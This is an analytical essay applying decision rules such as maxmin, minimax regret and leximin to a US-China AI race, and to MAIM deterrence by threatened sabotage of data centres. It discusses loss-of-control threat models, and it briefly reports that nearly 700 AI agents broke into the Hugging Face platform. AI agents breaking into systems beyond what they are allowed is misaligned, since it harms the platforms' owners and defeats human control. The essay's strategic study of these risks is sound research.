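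Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Bessent also said that competition for AI supremacy wouldn't affect the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

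The leaders' meeting was separate from the promised dialogue, which was still to come. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, described the next round as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as the 27th without naming a source.

These agreements do little to make a promise to share more credible. A government might learn through an incident channel that an intrusion was an accident, but not how close its rival was to a decisive advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A cautious government could reasonably take seriously the possibility that a promise to share is unlikely to be kept.

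### When attacking becomes the cautious choice

In the running example, suppose the chance that the rival keeps a settlement is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. If the rival breaks it, the party becomes the loser and gets 1 unit, which has a utility of 0. The chance of winning the race is still between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose the party has a third option, preventive action, with a chance of success between 0.9 and 1. If it succeeds, the race stops and the party keeps its present 10 units, which have a utility of 1; otherwise the party is again the loser. These figures are assumed, but the narrow range reflects the idea that a state might know more about how to disable a rival's data centres today than about whether the rival will keep its word in ten years.

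| Option | Credible chance of success | Utility if it succeeds | Expected utility at the midpoint | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 0.2 to 1 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| Racing | 0.2 to 0.8 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Prevention | 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Expected utility ranks the settlement first and prevention last, because even a successful attack achieves so little. Maxmin reverses this ranking and puts prevention first, because the party can be fairly sure of getting that small gain.

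Forethought argues that two parties can accept a deal without a guarantee if it is attractive enough to justify some chance of failure. That holds here under expected utility, since the settlement beats racing at even odds if its chance of surviving exceeds 0.54. The party could therefore accept any chance of betrayal below 46%. A maxmin party judges the deal by its lowest credible chance of surviving. If that is 0.2, even this attractive deal is worth less to the party than an unattractive attack.

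Measured in units, the maxmin values are very close together. Prevention is worth the same as a guaranteed 7.9 units, racing 6.3 and the settlement 5.5. All three are less than the 10 units the party holds today, so it is choosing the smallest loss. At the midpoints, by contrast, the settlement is worth about 166 units and prevention about 9.

The reversal also depends on the logarithmic scale. With linear utility, prevention is worth at most 10 units, while racing is worth about 2,001 at worst and the doubtful settlement about 1,001. A party with linear utility would therefore race under either rule. Maxmin favors prevention only for a party that is averse to ambiguity and also cares far more about keeping what it has than about winning the future.

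### How small changes reverse the ranking

Let *p* be the lowest credible chance of winning the race, *q* the lowest credible chance that the rival keeps the settlement, and *s* the lowest credible chance that prevention succeeds. If every failure has a utility of 0, maxmin puts prevention first only when

*s* > 4*p* and *s* > 3.7*q*.

Since *s* can't exceed 1, *p* must be below 0.25 and *q* below about 0.27. So the party must take seriously the possibility that it would probably lose the race and that its rival would probably cheat. If failed prevention has some other utility *F*, the left-hand side of both conditions becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*F*.

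The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Prevention | Racing | Settlement | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Prevention |
| Prevention's lowest chance of success falls to 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Racing |
| Failed prevention has a utility of −4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Racing |
| The settlement's lowest chance of survival rises to 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | Settlement |
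| Any loser keeps 2 units, not 1 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.98 | Racing |

The first two changes would be easy to justify. A government may be unsure that sabotage would work, and a failed attack on a nuclear power might do far more harm than losing a race. Prevention stops ranking first once the utility of failure is below −1, so failure doesn't have to be as bad as −4, the example's utility for loss of control.

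Successful prevention might also achieve less than the example assumes. If the rival rebuilt its project and the party then had to race at the same odds, the worst-case value of prevention would be only 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is lower than either alternative.

Removing the case for attacking isn't enough to make the party settle. In three of the four variations it races, although racing beats settling by only 0.06. A slightly better worst case would make settling the best choice. If the lowest credible chance of a kept promise rises above about 0.22, settling beats racing, and above about 0.24 it also beats prevention. So even a modest inspection system could change a maxmin party's choice if it ruled out the worst suspicions. A system that made honest behaviour easier to confirm but didn't rule out a large secret project would make no difference under this rule.

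### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues give the best-known argument for making preventive action part of a strategy. They focus on superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, leaving its rivals at its mercy and unable to protect themselves even with nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not it goes as its builders intend.

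Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that it would be relatively easy to stop a state's bid for dominance, by means ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects such a response, none will dare to make an open bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what happens inside them.

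The threat is supposed to make actual sabotage unnecessary, and the example shows roughly how strong a deterrent it could be. Let *d* be the chance that a rival disables the racer's project and leaves it as the loser, and let *p* now be the racer's chance of winning if nobody does. Racing is then worth 4*p*(1 − *d*). For the maxmin party, racing is worth less than even the doubtful settlement once a *d* of 8% is credible. Without the threat, an expected-utility maximizer with linear utility values racing at about 5,000 units and settling at about 3,000, so it would give up racing only at a *d* of about 40%. Threats of sabotage should therefore work best on ambiguity-averse rivals.

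The same attitude makes the threat dangerous. Deterrence requires a state that will attack if provoked and otherwise hold back. At the figures in the first table, a maxmin party would be willing to carry out the threat, because it ranks prevention above everything else, but that ranking also gives it no reason to wait for its rival to make a bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues give different accounts of whether their regime, MAIM, already exists. Their abstract presents it as the situation that AI superpowers are already in, the executive summary says that "we are already approaching" it, and the introduction says only that it could emerge. If it already existed, we would expect governments to behave as if a bid for dominance would bring an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr sees little sign of that. He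 writes that American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking, so any red line would be vague. A side that reached superintelligence before it was hit could block the attack, so the threat might make both sides hurry.

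He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could still retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, states would be permanently ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. In an earlier essay with two colleagues, he warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In the example, Mazarr's first doubts lower *s*, and his warning about war lowers *F*. Either change alone is enough to remove prevention from first place. His point about hundreds of targets applies mainly to physical attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues also consider covert sabotage. A cyberattack that ruins a training run requires hitting far fewer targets and is less likely to start a war. But its effects may last only until the rival repairs the damage, and prevention that only delays the rival scored 0.72 in the example, below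 both racing and settling.

### Restraint and resilience

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience. Governments would hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure so that no first strike could destroy it. They would also improve cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and prepare society to keep working through disruption.

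The proposal rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and along several technical paths. Even a brilliant system would need years to turn discoveries into tested products and weapons. If that's right, there will be no single moment when one side can impose its will on the other. Mazarr expects a growing series of separate dangers, some from hostile users and some from systems that escape control. VOA's article on the incident channel reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident fits Mazarr's description, but it doesn't show that a sudden lead is impossible.

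Resilience would reduce prevention's lowest chance of success, because dispersed and hardened projects are harder to sabotage. It would also leave a society with less to lose by coming second, because the society could withstand a stronger rival. In the example, if losers keep 2 units instead of 1, prevention drops from first place to last, even if its chance of success stays the same. But racing then ranks first, so a maxmin party would prefer to settle only if resilience were combined with better guarantees.

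Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything, and that leaders might act on a fear of sudden defeat even if the fear were mistaken. A maxmin party is especially likely to act on that fear. Even if it thinks gradual progress is far more probable, it will judge its options by the case of a sudden decisive lead as long as it finds that case credible.

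A government that saw its rival about to get far ahead could break its pledge not to attack, just as it could break a pledge to share. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The other country could also see his call for continued investment as racing.

The plan also has an internal conflict, because Mazarr wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI projects but also to conceal parts of its own. If a government hides a data centre to protect it from a rival's missiles, the rival's inspectors cannot check it either. Without inspections, a cautious government has little reason to raise its lowest estimate of the probability that a settlement would be kept.

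## What can worst-case rules say when every option may end in catastrophe?

A settlement could end in disaster even if every side keeps to it. It divides what advanced AI will produce but doesn't stop anyone from building the AI, which might escape human control whoever builds it. Preventive action doesn't remove this danger either, because the attacker and any countries it didn't attack may keep building AI. In the running example, racing, settling and prevention can therefore all end in loss of control, with a utility of −4.

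### A three-way tie

Abraham Wald's worst-outcome rule, or maximin, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a party using it only has to rank the outcomes from better to worse, without assigning them utilities.

If nobody could lose control of AI and both sides were certain to keep their word, the worst result of settling would be 3.7 and the worst result of racing would be 0, so the rule would favour settling. Once every option can end at −4, all three tie. They still tie even if the party thinks racing has a 50% chance of ending in loss of control and settling has only a one-in-a-million chance.

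The rule can also give too much weight to a small difference between worst outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. The worst-outcome rule picks the first option, even if the 5 has only a 1% chance. Similarly, if loss of control were slightly worse after a settlement than after a race, say −4.1, the rule would recommend racing, however unlikely loss of control was after a settlement.

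### Comparing the next-worst outcomes

Leximin extends the rule to break ties. If two options have equally bad worst outcomes, it compares their next-worst outcomes, and so on until the outcomes differ.

This works well for a settlement that is certain to be kept. Its only outcome besides loss of control is worth 3.7, while a racer might lose and get 0, so leximin recommends settling. It works much less well if the rival might break its promise.

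| Option | Worst outcome | Next-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Settling, if the rival may cheat | −4 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Prevention | −4 | 0 | 1 |

The options now tie on their two worst outcomes, so leximin compares their best outcomes. Winning is slightly better than sharing, so leximin ranks racing first, even though the rule is meant for extreme caution.

A party could instead list every case that might arise, but then the answer depends on how it describes the cases. If it would either win or lose a race, and its rival would either keep or break a settlement, there are four cases. Racing and settling each yield 0 in two of them, so leximin compares the better outcomes, where racing comes out ahead. If the party then splits "the rival keeps its promise" into keeping it gladly and keeping it reluctantly, there are six cases, and racing yields 0 in three of them while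 settling yields 0 in only two. Leximin now favors settling, although the party has learned nothing new.

### Ignoring remote possibilities

Another way to break the tie is to ignore catastrophes that are too improbable or fanciful. Defenders of precaution usually want such a limit. Hopster, a researcher at the University of Twente, notes that it goes by several names, including the "anti-paranoia requirement" and the "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles.

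Suppose a party ignores any catastrophe with a chance below 1%. If the chance is 40% under racing and 2% under settling, both catastrophes count and the options still tie, despite the 38-point gap. If the chance is 1.1% under racing and 0.9% under settling, only the catastrophe from racing counts, so the rule favors settling because of a gap of 0.2 points.

Applying the threshold also requires the probability information that the party lacked when it turned to a worst-case rule. A party that finds every figure from 0.1% to 20% credible can't tell whether the risk passes the threshold. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the encyclopedia describes, avoids numbers by asking whether there are good scientific arguments for a threat, judged by qualities such as coherence and explanatory power. This test would exclude fanciful disasters, but loss of control would probably count as plausible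 whether the parties race or settle, so the two options would tie again.

### Back to sets of priors

Maxmin expected utility does take probabilities into account, though only some of them. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe under an option, and let *v* be the option's lowest expected utility if people stay in control. We assume that any credible chance of catastrophe can go with any credible chance of winning or of a kept promise. The option's expected utility is then

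(1 − *c*)*v* − 4*c*.

Since *v* is always above −4, this falls as *c* rises. The option's score therefore depends only on the highest credible chance of catastrophe.

Suppose this chance is between 15% and 20% if the party races. If the lowest credible chance of winning is 0.2, racing scores −0.16. The next table compares this score with that of the doubtful settlement from the previous section, where the chance that the rival keeps the settlement could be as low as 0.2.

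| Credible chance of catastrophe under the settlement | Maxmin score of settling | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 20% | −0.21 | No |
| 1% to 20% | −0.21 | No |
| 1% to 18% | −0.11 | Yes |

Evidence that settling might be almost free of danger, as in the second row, doesn't change its maxmin score. An expected-utility maximizer using the midpoints in that row would value settling at about 1.57 and racing at 0.95, so it would settle. A maxmin party races until something rules out the highest estimates of the settlement's risk.

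If two options have the same highest credible chance of catastrophe, maxmin ranks them as though catastrophe were impossible. If that chance is 20% for all three options in this example, prevention still comes first, followed by racing and then the doubtful settlement.

Equal upper limits are most likely when evidence is poor. A government that doesn't know how control might fail has little basis for setting the settlement's upper limit below the race's. If it finds every probability from 0 to 1 credible, each option scores −4 and the options tie, as they do under Wald's rule.

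A settlement that is certain to be kept is much less fragile. In the table, it would beat racing unless its own highest credible chance of catastrophe exceeded about 50%. Most of the difficulty arises when doubts about control and doubts about the promise occur together.

### When does precaution justify looking only at the worst case?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the worst-outcome rule suits only some decisions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recounts Gardiner's example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, B seems the sensible choice.

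Gardiner built on conditions that John Rawls had proposed in his theory of justice. The rule is reasonable when:

- nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are
- the decision maker cares relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The AI case comes close on the likelihoods. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction, and data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. Such wide disagreement suggests that the odds are ambiguous, and the number of specialists who take the threat seriously suggests that it is realistic.

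How much a party cares about gains beyond a settlement depends on its utility function. With logarithmic utility, dominance adds little to an even settlement, but with linear utility it is worth twice as much as one. A party with linear utility therefore does care about the further gains, and the condition fails. It also fails for a leader who values power for its own sake.

The larger obstacle is that Gardiner's conditions require an acceptable guaranteed minimum. If a settlement can end in loss of control, it guarantees only −4, and anyone would care about doing better than that. The AI case would meet the conditions only if some option, perhaps a verified halt by every developer, reliably removed the danger.

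A party may not need a worst-case rule. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from "bounded uncertainty", in which the probability lies between known limits. When uncertainty is bounded, regulators can use breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even if the benefits are at the low end of that range.

The same method works for a settlement that is certain to be kept. Racing is worth at most 3.2, when it has a 0.8 chance of winning and no danger of catastrophe. The settlement is worth more than that as long as its chance of ending in catastrophe is below about 6.5%. A party that could establish that the chance is below this limit should settle under both expected utility and maxmin.

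Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, raises a more basic objection. He argues that the strong form of the principle is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every step creates some risk. This applies well to AI, where racing risks loss of control, settling risks betrayal, prevention risks war, and stopping might leave dominance to a rival. In his later article, Sunstein adds that eliminating the worst case can mean giving up enormous benefits.

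Strictly, the objection applies to a rule that prohibits any action that might cause a catastrophe. The worst-outcome rule only ranks options, so it can't forbid all of them. But when every option has the same worst outcome, it permits them all, which gives a government no more guidance than forbidding them all. Gardiner's conditions avoid the problem by restricting the rule to cases with a safe option, so they offer no advice when there isn't one. *There is no core to precaution*, a direct reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture what precaution requires.

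### Three models of a dangerous race

People can focus on the worst case for reasons other than ambiguity. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* contrasts ambiguity aversion with risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Three analyses of the AI race make catastrophe central, but none includes ambiguity aversion.

#### Roussel and colleagues: when pausing pays

Roussel and colleagues apply their 15% risk of catastrophe only when a racing state wins, since a winner that has paused to maximize safety carries none. They find four possible situations, depending on how bad loss of control would be and how far ahead the leading state is:

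- In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does.
- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Let *C* be how bad loss of control is compared with how good a safe win is. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these thresholds:

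| Pausing is the better choice | Lower technological uncertainty | Higher technological uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 0.8 |
| Even if the rival races | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 2.2 |

The thresholds fall as uncertainty rises because speed adds less to a state's chance of winning. Racing against a rival that has paused raises that chance from 50% to about 82% in the first column, but only to about 68% in the second. The running example's utilities of 4, 0 and −4 correspond to a *C* of 1. Two states with those utilities would race under the lower uncertainty, but a mutual pause would be stable under the higher uncertainty.

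Roussel and colleagues write of "fundamental uncertainty", but their model treats it as risk, because each level of technological uncertainty produces one exact chance of winning and the states maximize expected utility. Ambiguity about the 15% figure would strengthen the case for pausing. If a maxmin state found a 30% risk credible and racing remained just as fast, the threshold of 1.6 would fall to about 0.3. This result depends on a mutual pause removing the danger entirely, which rules out a tie between catastrophic options.

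#### Tan: why a known danger may not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let *π* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the damage that each player suffers if it isn't safe. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

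leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player wants to lead whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.8, *V* is 100, *D* is 500 and *I* is 10. The leader's expected loss is 30 and the follower's is 100, so each player would rather deploy first. Tan calls the range in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". With these figures, it covers prizes between 12.5 and 137.5. Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region.

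Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a player believes its system would be safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to reduce the danger. With *D* at 500, believing its system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe adds 50 to the apparent benefit of leading.

Tan proposes sharing the prize so that the follower loses less. In the example, giving the follower about 48% of it, close to an even split, would raise the deployment threshold to the level that is best for both players together. Tan suggests setting the share higher than the calculation requires, because nobody can observe *π* or *D* directly.

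That advice allows for deep uncertainty, but the model treats uncertainty as risk, with risk-neutral players who use a single value of *π*. Replacing that value with a range would change little. If *π* could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, a maxmin player would judge both leading and following at 0.6, so the expected damage would still cancel. The smallest prize worth racing for would rise only from 12.5 to about 16.7. Tan's result doesn't depend on the players knowing the odds of disaster, as long as those odds are the same whoever deploys.

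#### Katzke and Futerman: why the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to steal the technology or attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could suddenly overpower every army would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and such a sudden leap would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power within their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint.

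The argument doesn't apply to a state that expects gradual progress and wants only a general technological lead, a distinction Katzke and Futerman accept.

They also describe a state that regards subjugation as no better than human extinction. It believes that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, leading to loss of control or Chinese dominance. Such a state would build. The worst-outcome rule would rank the two options equally, because either can end in an outcome that the state considers worst. A state with these values would face the same tie with any settlement that a rival might break to dominate it.

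The example uses single probabilities, so it treats uncertainty as risk. The wider argument takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and doesn't model ambiguity either. A maxmin version would compare the highest credible probability of catastrophe under each option. If the state couldn't rule out a 25% danger from its own project but was confident of the 20% figure for China, it would hold back.

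#### Is the rival already racing?

Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than their conclusions suggest. All three expect a state to race if its rival is certain to race. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, whereas Katzke and Futerman ask what each state would do if it could trust the other to hold back.

In Tan's example, deploying brings an expected loss of 30, while waiting brings an expected loss of 100 if the rival deploys and none if nobody does. A player should therefore wait if the chance that the rival deploys is below 30%. A maxmin player would use the highest chance it found credible, so it might deploy an unsafe system even if it thought its rival would probably hold back.

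Better monitoring could reduce that highest estimate. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that rivals could easily observe. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

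## Does minimising regret give a different answer?

Options tie under the worst-outcome rule when each can end in loss of control, because the rule ranks them only by how bad their worst outcomes are. Minimax regret ranks them by how much better the party could have done by choosing differently. If loss of control would have followed whatever the party chose, the party has nothing to regret, so that possibility gives it no reason to prefer one option to another.

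Leonard Savage proposed the regret rule in 1951. According to the economist Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Savage thought the worst-outcome rule "ultrapessimistic" because it could make people ignore evidence, however much they had.

### Giving up dominance as a loss

An option's regret in a given state of the world is the utility of the best available option in that state minus the utility of the option itself. In symbols, if *w*(*c*, *s*) is the utility of option *c* in state *s*, its regret is

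max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *d* runs through all the available options. The party finds each option's largest regret over all states and picks the option for which this figure is smallest.

In this version of the running example, utility is linear, the split is even, the rival is certain to keep the agreement, and there is no risk of losing control.

| Option | Regret if the party would win the race | Regret if it would lose | Largest regret |
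|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| Settling for 5,000 units | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Racing wins by one unit, so the party is almost indifferent. But the worst-outcome rule favours settling, since 5,000 units is far better than 1.

If the settlement offers only 30%, or 3,000 units, the two rules give different answers. The largest possible regret from settling rises to 7,000 units and that from racing falls to 2,999, so a regret minimiser races. Settling is still the better choice under maxmin expected utility, because racing is worth only about 2,001 units at the lowest credible chance of winning.

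With logarithmic utility and an even split, a party settles under both rules. A party that settles when it would have won gives up only 0.3 in utility, whereas one that races and loses gives up 3.7. Under minimax regret, forgone dominance counts as a loss, but this loss is large only for parties whose utility is close to linear.

The next table gives the smallest settlement that a party would accept under each rule. It adds a party that values any amount at its square root, which makes it less risk-averse than the party with logarithmic utility.

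| Utility | Expected utility at 0.5 | Maxmin, 0.2 to 0.8 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,000.5 units | 2,001 units | 5,000.5 units |
| Square root | 2,550 units | 433 units | 2,550 units |
| Logarithmic | 100 units | 6.3 units | 100 units |

Minimax regret gives the same answer here as expected utility with even odds of winning. A regret minimiser switches from racing to settling when the largest possible regret is the same for both, which happens when the settlement's utility is halfway between those of winning and losing. That midpoint is also the expected utility of racing at even odds. So a party that adopts minimax regret because it can't justify any probability acts as if it had given winning a probability of 0.5.

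Manski also describes a version of the rule for parties with a set of priors. They calculate an option's average regret under each prior and judge the option by the highest average. With priors ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, this multiplies every regret in the first table by 0.8 and leaves the choice unchanged. Two regret minimisers with this range each demand half the total, which leaves nothing to bargain over, whereas two maxmin parties with linear utility and the same range had 60% left.

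Under this version, unlike under maxmin, good news can change the choice. If a party learned that its chance of winning might be as high as 0.95, the even settlement's highest average regret would rise from 4,000 to 4,750, while racing's would stay at about 3,999. The party would then have a clear reason to race, though under maxmin it would still settle.

Anything that makes victory less valuable has the opposite effect. If the race destroyed a tenth of the prize, leaving the winner 9,000 units, the largest regret from settling in the first table would fall to 4,000 and the party would settle. Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect in their expected-utility model, where losing control doesn't have to be as harmful for a mutual pause to be stable if the winner's advantage is smaller.

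### Settling part of the future

So far, the party has had to choose between racing for everything and settling everything. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can divide a population between two treatments without knowing which is better. Under the worst-outcome rule, the planner still gives everyone the same treatment, but under minimax regret the planner divides the population, which limits the damage if either treatment turns out to be worse. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) cites a proof that minimax regret always mixes two options when it is unclear which is better.

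Suppose a party could likewise settle part of the future and race for the rest. With linear utility, Manski's formula gives the fraction to settle as

racing's largest regret / (racing's largest regret + settling's largest regret).

If the settlement offered an even split, the party would put 4,999 / 9,999, or about half, of future resources under it and race for the rest. It would end up with about 7,500 units if it won and 2,500 if it lost, and its largest regret would fall from about 5,000 to about 2,500. If the settlement offered only 30%, the party would put about 30% of future resources under it and race for the other 70%.

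Partial commitment also changes the answer for a party with logarithmic utility. It would settle about two-thirds of the total and race for the remaining third, because this reduces its largest regret from 0.30 to 0.18. A maxmin party with the same utility would still settle everything.

When utility is linear, a coin toss between racing and settling gives the same average regret as an even split between them, but the coin toss commits the party fully to one option. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) proposes squaring regrets before averaging them, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. In the even-split example, the coin toss has about twice the mean squared regret of the split.

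Rivals probably could not divide an AI race this way. Manski assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient, but in the race, the winner of the contested part might use its decisive advantage to seize the settled part too. If so, a losing party would get 1 unit however much it had settled, so settling half would not protect it. Forethought's staged agreements, which cover some resources now and leave the rest for later, have the same weakness.

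### When the rival may cheat

If the rival may cheat, minimax regret and maxmin disagree more sharply. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, the settlement, racing and prevention each had a range of credible chances of success. The scores below assume that these chances are independent.

| Option | Maxmin value (higher is better) | Highest average regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
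| Settlement | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| Racing | 0.80 | 2.96 |
| Prevention | 0.90 | 3.04 |

Minimax regret reverses the maxmin ranking and agrees with expected utility at the midpoints. A party that attacks a rival that would have kept its promise gives up far more than it protects, and regret includes that full loss.

The result depends on using the credible ranges. Without any probabilities, settling and prevention each have a largest regret of 4, because the rival might cheat on the settlement, or prevention might fail, when the party would have won the race. Racing's largest regret is 3.7, so the party would race.

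Loss of control creates a similar problem. A catastrophe adds no regret if no option could have prevented it, but it does if the party could have avoided it. Suppose racing might end in catastrophe when settling would have been safe, and settling might end in catastrophe when racing would have brought a safe victory. With loss of control valued at −4, the largest regrets are 7.7 for racing and 8 for settling. The party would race because of this difference of 0.3, however unlikely the second possibility was.

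### An option that nobody chooses

Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones, even if nobody picks the new one. This can be seen when the lowest credible chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.27 and everything else stays the same. Settling has its highest average regret when the chance of winning is 0.8 and the chance that the rival keeps its promise is 0.2.

| Case | Probability | Settling's regret without prevention | Settling's regret with prevention |
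|---|---|---|---|
| Party would win, rival keeps its promise | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Party would win, rival cheats | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |
| Party would lose, rival keeps its promise | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Party would lose, rival cheats | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.61 | 2.77 |

In the last of the four cases, racing and settling both fail, so a party with only those two options has nothing to regret. If it could also have attacked successfully and kept its present holdings, it would regret not attacking.

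Racing's highest average regret is 2.70 whether or not prevention is available, because it occurs when the rival is certain to keep its promise. So the party settles if prevention is unavailable and races if it is available. The party never chooses prevention itself, which has a highest average regret of 3.04.

This violates an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff, who wrote in 1954 that an "undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such violations as very widespread under minimax regret. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that they never happen under maxmin expected utility, because that rule scores each option separately. Savage eventually lost faith in all minimax rules and listed them among statistics' "ill-founded"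 devices (Savage 1972).

Manski replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own intuition, and that violating the axiom matters only if it makes someone worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can't judge a choice by such axioms without considering its context.

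The economist Jörg Stoye developed a weaker axiom that minimax regret does satisfy, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts it unchanged. Under this axiom, adding options that aren't strictly best in any state can't alter the choice among the old ones. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out the influence of decoys, which are clearly inferior options added to make another option look good. Prevention can affect the choice in the example only because it is the best response when the party would lose the race and the rival would cheat. If retaliation would make an attack as bad as losing, adding prevention wouldn't affect the choice.

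These replies show that the rule isn't foolish, but in practice a government adviser who wanted a race could still get one by keeping a military strike on the list of options, even if everyone knew that the government would never choose it.

### Regret across thousands of futures

Robust decision making is a way of testing plans when people can't agree on the odds. Lempert and Popper, two analysts at RAND, began developing it in the early 1990s while working on climate change and eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. They look for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives in every plausible future. This is a looser standard than minimising regret, because an action's shortfall from the best alternative only has to be tolerable, rather than as small as possible.

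Analysts start with several candidate plans and run a computer model thousands or millions of times, changing the assumptions each time. They then look for the conditions under which each plan fails and revise the plans to cope with them. Lempert warns in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world.

A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), applies minimax regret in a similar way. It builds 100 different models from the published literature and finds a good emissions policy for each, averaging over the uncertain numbers within that model. It then tests every policy in all 100 models and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. The study uses probabilities within each model but doesn't assign them to the models themselves. As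 its title indicates, accounting for the disagreement between models favours faster emissions cuts.

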